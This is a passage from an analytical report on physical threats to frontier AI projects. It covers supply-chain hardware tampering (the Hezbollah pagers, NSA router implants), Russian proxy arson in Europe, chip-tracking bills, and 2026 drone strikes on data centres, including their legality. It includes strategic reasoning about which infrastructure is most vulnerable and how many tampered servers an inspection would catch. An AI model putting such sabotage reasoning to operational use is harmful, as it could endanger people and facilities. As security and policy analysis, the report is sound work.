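| Transformers | Manufacturers in several countries, hauliers and installers | A power cut and a long wait for a replacement |
| Cooling | Makers of pumps, chillers and controllers, and contractors | Overheating that forces a shutdown |

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its buyer. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), points out that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Each sale also gives saboteurs an opportunity to tamper with the hardware. In December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that the Chinese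 government partly owns one of Nvidia's main partners in Southeast Asia. This is not evidence of tampering, but a state that owns part of a supplier wouldn't need to intercept a shipment to reach the hardware.

The chip is the hardest part to alter in transit, because its circuits are microscopic and sealed in a package. An attacker would probably have to change them at the design stage. The boards and power supplies around the chip are easier to reach.

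Power transformers take much longer to replace than servers. *Data Centers at Risk*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, reports that delivery times have grown from under a year to more than four years, and that only two American plants can build the large units that the most important data centers need. China makes over 70% of the world's transformer steel and dominates production of the wafers used in optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for fiber cables. Transceivers might be easier to plant a fault in than steel because they contain electronics.

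### Routers, power supplies and pagers

*How the NSA Tampers with US-Made Internet Routers* (Greenwald, 2014) describes a leaked June 2010 report by the head of a department at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on electronic communications. According to the report, the agency received or intercepted routers and servers bound for foreign customers, installed surveillance tools, repacked the devices with a factory seal and sent them on.

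Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, quotes a fuller version of the document, which describes an implant that took several months to make contact. The NSA knew the device would become part of the internet backbone of Syria's state telecoms company, but discovered only afterwards that the country's mobile network used the same backbone. The agency had never got into that mobile network before.

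This was espionage, though the same access might have let the NSA cut Syria's communications. The implant had to connect back to the agency, so a customer who watched outgoing traffic closely might have noticed it. Hardening a network therefore gives some protection against tampered hardware.

Iran has described a case of tampering closer to what a saboteur of AI would want. Its nuclear chief said in 2007 that someone had tampered with power supplies imported from Turkey, which failed and destroyed 50 centrifuges at Natanz in 2006. Iran is the only source for this claim, and it had reason to blame foreigners for its own accidents.

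The best-documented sabotage through tampered hardware took place in Lebanon in September 2024, when thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded, followed by walkie-talkies the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), a Reuters investigation republished by Dawn.

Two retired Mossad agents described how the agency prepared the attack in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. Mossad began work on the walkie-talkies more than ten years before the attack, and Hezbollah bought over 16,000. But fighters wore them only in battle, and Mossad wanted a device members would carry all the time. In 2022 it learned that Hezbollah was buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, and started developing a model with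 explosives hidden inside.

Mossad used shell companies to license the Gold Apollo brand and made the pagers itself, rather than intercepting a shipment. Because no such pager had existed before, someone had to invent a history for it. Reuters found online shops and forum posts that praised its battery. A saleswoman whom Hezbollah already knew offered the first batch free. When the pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put them through airport scanners, which found nothing.

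Hezbollah's own security measures helped the plan succeed. That same month its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told members to stop using mobile phones because Israel could trace them, Dawn reported, citing the New York Times. Pagers seemed safer because they were very hard to tap, and by September about 5,000 members were carrying the rigged ones.

Mossad had started on the pagers about two years before Nasrallah's order, so this was not simply displacement, with Israel turning to explosives after losing the phones. Hezbollah's distrust of phones mainly made a channel that Israel had already prepared far more effective. An AI project could make the same mistake if it hurriedly replaced suspect equipment with products it didn't know well.

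Accounts differ on how close Hezbollah came to discovering the plot. An official quoted in The National's *Hezbollah still searching for answers a year after Israel's deadly pager attacks* (2025) said the group already suspected the pagers because the batteries overheated and ran down quickly, so Mossad brought the explosions forward. Reuters's source said the batteries caused no great alarm, and Hezbollah was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. Both accounts could be true if Mossad acted on hints of suspicion without knowing how seriously Hezbollah took the problem. A state with tampered equipment inside a rival's AI project might also feel pressed to use it before the rival found it.

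### Claims without public proof

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had placed chips the size of a grain of rice on circuit boards made for the American server company Supermicro. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cyber security agency said they had no reason to doubt Apple and Amazon, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021. But nobody has publicly produced one of the chips in eight years, even though finding one would have made a security researcher famous. The story is probably wrong, at least on the scale Bloomberg described.

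Reuters reported in May 2025 that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. Inverters turn the current from solar panels and batteries into the kind that power grids use. A hidden radio could let an outsider bypass a firewall. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts found. Manufacturers also add radios for maintenance and sometimes document them badly, so the radios alone don't prove that anyone planned sabotage.

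In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export controls, but the regulator published no technical evidence. Nvidia says its AI chips contain no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware. By January 2026 China had let three of its largest technology companies buy a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. China would hardly have allowed this if it were convinced that Nvidia sabotaged its products.

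The reported American trackers are more plausible. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters story in which two people with direct knowledge said that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The trackers did no damage, but an agency that can hide a tracker in a shipment of AI servers could probably hide something harmful in one too.

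### Location checks in 2026

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would openly track advanced AI chips by requiring exporters to equip them with a way to tell whether anyone has diverted them. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. In November Congress was still considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

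The strictest option in the bill is a ping, in which a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond the reply takes, or 500 kilometers for a five-millisecond reply. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not catch more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

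The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

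The risk of sabotage depends partly on whether someone can turn a chip off or only track its location. In 2025 Foster told Reuters he was planning a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Whoever controlled that mechanism, or stole the means to operate it, could shut down an AI project remotely. Nvidia objects to kill switches for this reason, calling them single points of failure.

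The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that even location checks would create new vulnerabilities. Software experts cited by The Decoder think a chip can report its location without becoming less secure. The experts may be right, but a government that rejects kill switches and requires location checks will still have trouble persuading foreign buyers that it requires nothing more.

### Why tampering suits few targets

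Preparation takes a long time. Mossad needed about two years for the pagers, and in that time a frontier project might move its most important training to a newer site. The walkie-talkies still worked as weapons after ten years, but no frontier project would be training on ten-year-old chips. Electrical transformers suit slow preparation better because projects order them years ahead and keep them for decades.

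Targeting a single project is also difficult. A flaw built in at the chip factory could reach every customer, including companies in the attacker's own country. Mossad had a small version of this problem when its advertisements attracted buyers outside Hezbollah, and it put them off by quoting high prices. A saboteur who intercepts shipments can be more selective, but has to know which crates are going to which building.

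Then there is the question of how many machines to alter. Suppose a project buys 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers and takes apart 300 of them, or 2.4%, chosen at random. If a saboteur has altered *k* servers and inspectors can recognise the changes, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.024)*ᵏ*

The chance of detection is about 95% with 125 altered servers and about 22% with ten. Ten servers are easier to hide but would do less damage, since engineers remove machines that keep failing. Engineers also look for chips that produce wrong results without reporting an error, because ordinary manufacturing defects can cause this too. A saboteur would do better with a few altered parts that the whole site depends on, such as its power equipment.

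Tampered equipment, however, is very hard to make safe once it is installed. A project can patch a software flaw in a day, but it has to find and replace a tampered board. Better software security might even make hardware a more valuable target. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. It keeps model weights and code inside a protected part of the chip while they are in use, so it works only if the chip is genuine and unaltered.

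Companies can also guard the route. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, some used to have employees watch a production run at the factory, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive, and the company still had to trust the employees it sent.

A saboteur would usually get one attempt. One of the retired agents told CBS News, "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that."

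### What suspicion costs

A project that suspects tampering may lose time even if nobody has touched its hardware. It has to stop using the equipment, inspect it, or keep using it and doubt the results. If 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour sat idle for a month, the project would waste $144 million of computing time. The delay might matter more than the money, because no supplier could quickly replace that many chips.

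Suspicion has already hurt companies. Supermicro's shares lost about 40% of their value on the day of Bloomberg's story. *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (Scuiletti, 2014) reported that after the NSA disclosures, Cisco's chief executive wrote to President Obama that surveillance was undermining American technology sales. Cisco later offered to ship equipment to fake addresses. The retired agent who said that Mossad couldn't use the pagers again also said that people in Lebanon were afraid to turn on their air conditioners after the pager attack.

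A state could exploit this by spreading a false rumour about a rival's supplier, which would cost far less than tampering. But the rumour would have to be somewhat credible, and it might prompt the rival to check its equipment properly for the first time. Governments can also hurt their own industries. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 when those companies were short of computing power. Beijing may have been more interested in helping Chinese chipmakers than in backdoors, but either way its AI companies had fewer chips to choose from.

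### Who could tamper with whose equipment

The United States is best placed to tamper with chips bound for a Chinese project. Most AI chips sold outside the United States are American designs, and Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Buyers of smuggled chips can't easily ask the manufacturer whether they are genuine, so they have to trust middlemen. The National reported that Hezbollah's middlemen had been tricked by the promise of a good, fast deal and were not spies themselves.

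Export controls limit this opportunity, because the United States can't tamper with chips it keeps out of China. They also encourage Chinese projects to use Huawei chips, which would be harder for American agents to reach.

China could more easily tamper with optical parts, batteries and power electronics from its own factories than with the best American chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan. But if it wanted to slow American AI in general, it could stop exporting those parts. An embargo would need no secret preparation, and China could lift it in exchange for concessions.

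Taiwan's government could in theory do the most damage, since Taiwanese companies make the chips and assemble many of the servers. But it has almost no reason to, because it depends on American protection and its companies depend on their customers' trust. A foreign agency could still use a Taiwanese company without the company knowing. Gold Apollo's chairman says he knew nothing about the explosives when he licensed his brand.

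Smaller states could copy Israel's method, but a frontier project is harder to fool than Hezbollah was. It buys chips in enormous quantities from suppliers it knows, and it tests them heavily because faults are expensive. Equipment it buys in a hurry is easier to tamper with. A project facing a four-year wait for a transformer might well buy one from a broker it had never dealt with.

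## Arson, cut power and hired proxies

A state that can't tamper with a project's power transformers before delivery could pay someone to burn them afterwards. That person is a proxy, someone who carries out an attack for a state without being part of it, sometimes without knowing who they are working for. Russia has hired proxies across Europe since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They have set many fires but caused little lasting disruption so far.

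### How Russia hires saboteurs

The Kremlin probably sets the priorities and leaves the operations to its intelligence services, according to a November 2026 study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute. The service involved is often the GRU, Russian military intelligence. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarises the study.

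A GRU officer can arrange an arson without meeting the person who sets the fire, by giving the job to an intermediary, often someone with a criminal past, who finds people to do it. The Associated Press's *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign* reports, citing European officials, that one man accused of coordinating a plot to put explosives on cargo planes had previously smuggled guns.

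Intermediaries look for recruits on Telegram and TikTok, in prisons and among old acquaintances. The first job is usually small and badly paid, such as photographing a building. If the recruit does it, the jobs and the payments get bigger. After an attack, the organisers want to know the results. In September 2024 a network tried twice to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine's army, and it sent a Cuban to look at the damage.

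That case comes from *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague. It profiles 172 people involved in such attacks. About 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and almost all wanted money. A quarter had criminal records. About half travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards, and most of these were paid a few hundred euros. Roughly 90% worked with at least one other person, so the popular picture of a lone "disposable agent" is mostly wrong. The 26 who clearly supported the Kremlin were paid more, often several thousand euros, and took on harder jobs.

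### From a London warehouse to Starlink

British courts have examined one of these operations in detail. In March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, was a small-time drug dealer who had offered his services to the Russian mercenary group Wagner over Telegram. The fire did about £1 million of damage. Earl's contact refused to pay him, complaining that he had gone ahead without approval. Earl pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

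CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* calls this a principal-agent problem, in which the person doing the job and the person paying for it want different things. The two may also disagree about what the job was.

The incendiary parcels of July 2024 were more dangerous. They contained electric massagers filled with a magnesium-based substance, and they caught fire at DHL depots in Leipzig, Birmingham and near Warsaw. A Polish prosecutor concluded that the senders were testing a route for parcels to the United States and Canada. German police tested copies and found that the firefighting systems on most aircraft would have struggled to put them out. This account is based on investigators' findings, not a court verdict.

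In November 2025 explosives went off under a freight train on a Polish line that carries supplies to Ukraine. Elsewhere on the line, a train with almost 500 people on board stopped after a broken overhead cable smashed its windows. Nobody was hurt. Officials blame Yevgeny Ivanov, a Ukrainian. A court in Ukraine had already convicted him in absentia of plotting arson for the GRU. He left Poland after the attack, and ICCT reports that the attackers went to Belarus, where Poland can't easily bring them to trial.

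In 2026, attacks increasingly targeted arms companies. In *Russia's warfare in Europe is becoming less hybrid*, Ålander lists five arson attacks on defence plants in August alone, in Bulgaria, Estonia, Italy and Poland. Slovak authorities stopped a sixth. At Leipzig airport, someone tried and failed to blow up Ukrainian cargo planes with drones carrying explosives.

The closest case to an attack on an AI project came in late September, when arsonists burned a Starlink ground station near Warsaw. Ground stations connect satellites to the internet, so they depend on electricity and fiber much as small data centers do. German police have arrested three Turkish citizens and believe one of them organised the attack, according to The Insider's *German police arrest Turkish man suspected of organizing arson attack* (2026). Meduza's *Russian intelligence may have hired a Turkish crime gang* (2026)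 reports that Der Spiegel suspects a Turkish gang called the Daltons. Lithuanian police have linked Starlink fires in three EU countries to the same group. If that is right, a state can hire one gang to attack several of a company's sites.

### Did sabotage rise or fall in 2026?

At least five organisations count Russian operations in Europe, using different definitions. The risk company Dragonfly uses the widest and CSIS the narrowest. Cole (2026) gives Dragonfly's figures in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*.

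| Who counts | What they include | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Attacks and plots with physical effects, each backed by at least three credible sources | 3 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 34 in 2024 |
| Associated Press | Anything Western officials have linked to Russia, its proxies or Belarus, including vandalism and cyberattacks | 145 from 2022 to late 2025 |
| ICCT | Plots and attacks by identified or suspected proxies | 151 from February 2022 to February 2026 |
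| IISS | Several kinds of Russian operation, with sabotage as one category | Sabotage up 16% in the year to September 2026 |
| Dragonfly | Anything potentially linked to Russia, including stray military drones | 194 from January to August 2026, up 62% |

Sabotage rose steeply until 2024 and then dropped. The Associated Press recorded one arson or explosives plot in 2023, 26 in 2024 and six during most of 2025. Seth Jones of CSIS found only four acts of sabotage in the first half of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). Intelligence officials told the Associated Press that Moscow had probably paused the campaign to please the new Trump administration.

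Physical sabotage rose again in 2026. IISS recorded 14 arson attacks in the year to September, up from seven, and 11 incidents with explosives, up from four. *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) points out that IISS's total for all Russian operations fell over the same period. IISS's percentages imply a drop from about 100 to about 90. Russia seems to have carried out slightly fewer operations, but more of them involved fire or explosives. Dragonfly reported a much larger increase, but its figure is a poor measure of sabotage because stray drones made up over a third of its incidents.

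The most recent figures are also the least complete. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its latest update, 29 were older incidents that had only just come to light, and 20 of those dated from 2024. The dip in 2025 may therefore look smaller in a few years.

### How often the attacks fail

Nobody knows how often these plots fail, because the authorities keep many foiled ones secret. Of the seven plots Ålander lists for August 2026, five succeeded. Edwards and Seidenstein write in *The scale of Russian sabotage operations against Europe's critical infrastructure* that the recruits are often poorly trained and their attacks prone to detection or failure. In Estonia, a Moldovan hired to burn a Ukrainian restaurant was filmed running away with his arm on fire.

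Most of the known attacks did minimal damage, according to the Associated Press. One exception was a fire in May 2024 that destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre with about 1,400 shops and service outlets. Poland later concluded that Russian intelligence had ordered it. But IISS found that sabotage had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending grew by around 12% in both 2024 and 2025.

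The campaign takes up a lot of police time. The head of one large European intelligence service told the Associated Press that Russian interference now takes as much of his agency's time as terrorism. A similar campaign against an AI project would force it to pay for guards and patrols along power lines, and its managers would spend time on security that they could have spent on research.

### Did expelling spies create the proxies?

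European countries expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats and spies between Russia's invasion of Ukraine and October 2024, according to CSIS. Dragonfly found that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 and less than 10% since 2024. This looks like displacement, though it is unrelated to software.

The percentages are shares of a total that may have grown, so Russian officers may be carrying out as many attacks as they did before the war, with the proxies' attacks in addition. Dragonfly counted 177 incidents in 2024, and officers could have carried out as many as 17 of them. If there had been ten incidents a year before the war, the officers' 64% would have been about six.

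The timing also fits poorly with the idea that expulsions pushed Russia to use proxies. The biggest wave of expulsions came in the spring of 2022, but CSIS counted only three attacks that year and 34 two years later. Russia may have needed the time to build up its networks. CSIS says the expulsions explain the use of proxies only "in part", and thinks Russia stepped up its attacks because of Western aid to Ukraine and because it faced so few consequences for them. Riehle argues instead that Russian intelligence has returned to the thinking of the Soviet KGB, which planned to carry out sabotage only in the tense period before a war.

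The expulsions probably explain who lit the fires better than they explain why there were so many. Ålander cites the Polish security service's finding that Russia is now moving from one-off recruits to more professional networks.

Starlink is the one target where strong software defences might have led attackers to choose arson. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems belonging to Viasat, a satellite internet company whose customers included Ukraine's army. Weeks later Elon Musk said that Starlink had so far resisted Russian hacking and jamming. In 2026 arsonists burned Starlink ground stations. This sequence fits the displacement argument, but nobody has shown that Russia turned to arson because its hackers had failed. The same campaign also burned a shopping centre, which could not have been done by hacking.

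### What an AI campus needs from outside its fence

A project can put guards around a data center, but it can't put them around everything the data center depends on:

- **Electricity** arrives through substations, where transformers lower the voltage. If the supply fails and there is too little backup, the chips stop and so does the training run.
- **Fiber** connects the campus to the outside world. A run inside one campus can carry on for a while without it, but a run spread over several campuses can't.
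- **Gas** fuels the turbines at campuses that generate their own power. These campuses need the grid less and the pipeline more.
- **Water** carries away heat in some cooling systems. If cooling fails, operators have to shut the chips down quickly to save them.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warned that fairly cheap sabotage could put a leading AI data center out of action for months, partly because many replacement parts come from China. Gladstone left sensitive details out of the public version, so outsiders can't check how realistic the scenario is. Long waits for transformers make the scenario believable for a site with no spare.

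Activists have already shown how exposed power lines are. In March 2024 a far-left group set fire to an electricity pylon near Berlin and stopped production at Tesla's car factory for about a week. In September 2025 arsonists cut power to around 50,000 customers in the south-east of the city, and a letter claiming responsibility said the targets were companies in a local technology park. In January 2026 another fire left about 45,000 households without electricity, some of them for more than four days. The people who claimed responsibility for that fire complained about AI's energy use, among other things.

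In 2013 unknown gunmen shot at the Metcalf substation, which supplies Silicon Valley, and knocked out 17 transformers. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days and nobody has been charged.

Data centers themselves are harder to attack. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, as he picked up fake explosives from an undercover agent. He hoped to take down most of the internet, but it has too many spare routes for that to work. A serious fire inside a data center can still do lasting harm. After batteries caught fire by accident at a South Korean government data center in September 2025, most of the affected systems were still offline two weeks later.

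### How long a fire would delay a project

Suppose a site holds a share *s* of a project's computing power and stays down for *t* days. If the other sites can take over its work, the project loses about *s* × *t* days. The examples below use outages like the ones above, with an invented share of 30%:

| Outage | Share of computing lost | Days down | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut like Berlin's in January 2026 | 30% | 4 | 1 |
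| Substation damage like Metcalf's, with no rerouting | 30% | 27 | 8 |
| Six months without a key component | 30% | 180 | 54 |
| The same, at the project's only site | 100% | 180 | 180 |

The formula is too optimistic if the damaged site is the only one big enough for the project's largest training run. That run then has to wait, although smaller experiments can continue elsewhere. Spreading the run over several campuses would help but would also make the project more dependent on the fiber between them.

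In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it causes a six-month delay. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that China would cause such a delay, by some means, if it expected American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He ranks six possible methods from least to most severe, with hiring criminals second, after cyberattacks and before killing researchers. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* does not include hiring criminals. If Delaney's ordering is right, a state that could no longer hack AI projects could still hire criminals before resorting to missiles.

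China would first have to build networks of proxies. Russia can draw on a large diaspora and on recruits who can cross borders without showing a passport, and China has neither advantage to the same degree in the United States. It has tried to hire Americans for work that could involve violence, though. In 2022 US prosecutors accused Qiming Lin, an alleged Chinese intelligence agent, of asking a private investigator who was working with the FBI to stop a man from running for Congress, and of suggesting violence as one way to do it.

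A single fire would be unlikely to delay a project with spare sites by six months. If each attack caused an eight-day delay, a six-month delay would require about 22 successful attacks like the one on Metcalf, and the company would presumably hire more guards after the first. IISS recorded 25 arson and explosives incidents in all of Europe in the year to September 2026.

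## Military strikes on data centers

A hired arsonist might stop a data center for a few weeks by burning its substation, but a military strike could destroy the building and the chips inside it. When Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put military force on the fourth rung of their escalation ladder in March 2025, there were few examples of such strikes. Russia had fired some of its first cruise missiles of the 2022 invasion at Ukrainian government data centers, but such attacks became common only in 2026. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), published by CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17.

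The attacks of 2026 all took place during existing wars, and none was meant to stop a frontier AI project. They are good evidence of how much damage a strike does and how long repairs take, but poor evidence of whether a state would start a war over AI.

### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Fortune (2026), AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage.

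Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that back one another up if one catches fire or loses power. Iran knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the usual backup plans failed, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Banks and payment services lost access to their systems.

Early accounts underestimated the damage. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written in the first weeks of the war, called the damage moderate. In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups. AWS was still replacing the infrastructure after six months and gave no date for finishing.

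Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The US military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy at West Point. On March 11, an outlet close to the IRGC published a list of 29 "tech targets", including facilities of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Iran later declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets. In April, its armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi, and showed a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

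The threat seems to have changed the Emirati plans. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a campus that was to cover ten square miles and draw five gigawatts. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the project who expect the later phases to be spread across sites around the country, some of them underground. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going as planned.

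On March 11, a strike in Tehran also hit a data center linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the IRGC and the regular army. According to CSIS, the strike disrupted soldiers' pay and knocked out the bank's online services at least temporarily. CSIS does not name the attacker, but the United States and Israel were the only countries known to be bombing Tehran.

### Russia and Ukraine

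Russia began to concentrate on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September 2026. On September 17 its Defense Ministry announced that it had hit the largest one serving the Ukrainian military, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes Ukraine's largest military data center* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* reported that the Institute for the Study of War thought Russia was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield. If so, this was a kind of displacement, though it was caused by those setbacks rather than by hacking becoming less effective.

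The effects depended heavily on backups. When Russia damaged a data center of the telecoms company Datagroup on September 25, the company kept all its services running from other sites. The next day another company, Cosmonova, had to shut down its data center in Kyiv, and several television channels went off the air. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes both attacks. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that about 100,000 households lost their connection and that Ukrainian firms moved data abroad. Russia claimed responsibility for the strikes and said the sites processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces.

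Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, with drone strikes on its data centers in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir over four nights in early October. The strikes completely knocked out several modules at Kaluga, the largest site, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). People across Russia had trouble sending emails, making payments and navigating. A few days later, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

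The sites at Sasovo and Vladimir housed three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train language models. Together they have fewer than 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020. Four specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) expected serious damage, because the buildings used outside air for cooling and could have drawn in soot. Soot conducts electricity, so it can short-circuit servers that the fire never reached. But on October 26 Yandex announced that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

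Yandex has an obvious reason to play down its losses, while the specialists based their view on the design of the cooling system. Even by Yandex's account, the machines were out of use for at least two weeks. The rest of the equipment fared worse, and industry sources expected replacements to take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). In November Yandex confirmed that it had permanently lost 2.84% of its customers' data, according to Udinmwen's *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (2026).

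If the chips did survive, Yandex lost less of its ability to train models than one might guess from pictures of the burning buildings. An operator can move racks to another site if it has enough power and cooling. Finding such a site is much easier for 4,000 chips than for the hundreds of thousands at a frontier campus.

The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is years behind the leaders. It also pointed out that Russia can't easily replace its American chips. The damage from a strike therefore depends partly on how easily the victim can replace its chips. An American project could outbid other customers for new ones, but a Chinese project would have more trouble while US export controls last.

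### When a data center is a lawful target

Iran and Russia both justified their attacks by pointing to military use, which is what the law of war requires. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, Additional Protocol I, allows attacks only on military objectives and sets two conditions:

- The object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
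- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. The United States nevertheless uses much the same definition.

A data center that processes targeting information for an army meets both conditions, even if a private company owns it. Most cases are harder because military and civilian customers share the same building. Such a building can still be a lawful target, but the attacker must not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Deaths and injuries count as harm, but lawyers disagree about whether the loss of civilian data counts by itself. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), the best-known study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not consider data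 an "object" in the legal sense. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that essential civilian data needs protection too.

Iran's case for attacking Amazon looks weak by this standard. The particular data center has to contribute to military action, so Amazon's general support for the US military is not enough. Iranian state media said one aim of the Bahrain attack was to identify the role such centers play in military and intelligence work, which suggests that Iran didn't know. Russia's claims about Ukrainian telecoms companies are more plausible, since armies rely on commercial networks, but outsiders can't check the claims for each site.

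The Bank Sepah strike raises the separate question of whether a military may lawfully attack something that sustains a war without being part of the fighting, such as soldiers' pay. The United States considers some "war-sustaining" targets lawful and bombed the Islamic State's cash stores in 2016, but many other governments reject that view.

An AI project that is still training its model would be harder to justify as a target, even in wartime. "Purpose" in the first condition means intended future use, so a model that the armed forces plan to adopt might count. But the military advantage of an attack has to be definite, and nobody can be sure what a partly trained model will be able to do.

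In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an attack. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. A preventive strike on a frontier AI project would very probably be illegal as well.

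CSIS doubts that legal limits would restrain Iran or Russia. The law might still influence what other countries do, because they could more easily explain helping the victim of an illegal attack.

### Reaching a superpower's data centers

Frontier campuses are even larger targets than the sites hit in 2026. A proposed campus in Utah would cover 40,000 acres (about 62 square miles), with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. A campus that size would be impossible to hide but hard to destroy, because a drone that could cripple a small data center would damage only one of its many buildings. Like the arsonist, the attacker would do more harm by hitting the power or cooling that the buildings share.

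Distance protects American and Chinese data centers better than it protected those in the Gulf. Iran and Ukraine were attacking neighbours with cheap drones, but a Chinese attack on Utah would have to cross the Pacific and much of the United States. The Modern War Institute expects data centers inside the two countries to be safe from all but the most aggressive attacks.

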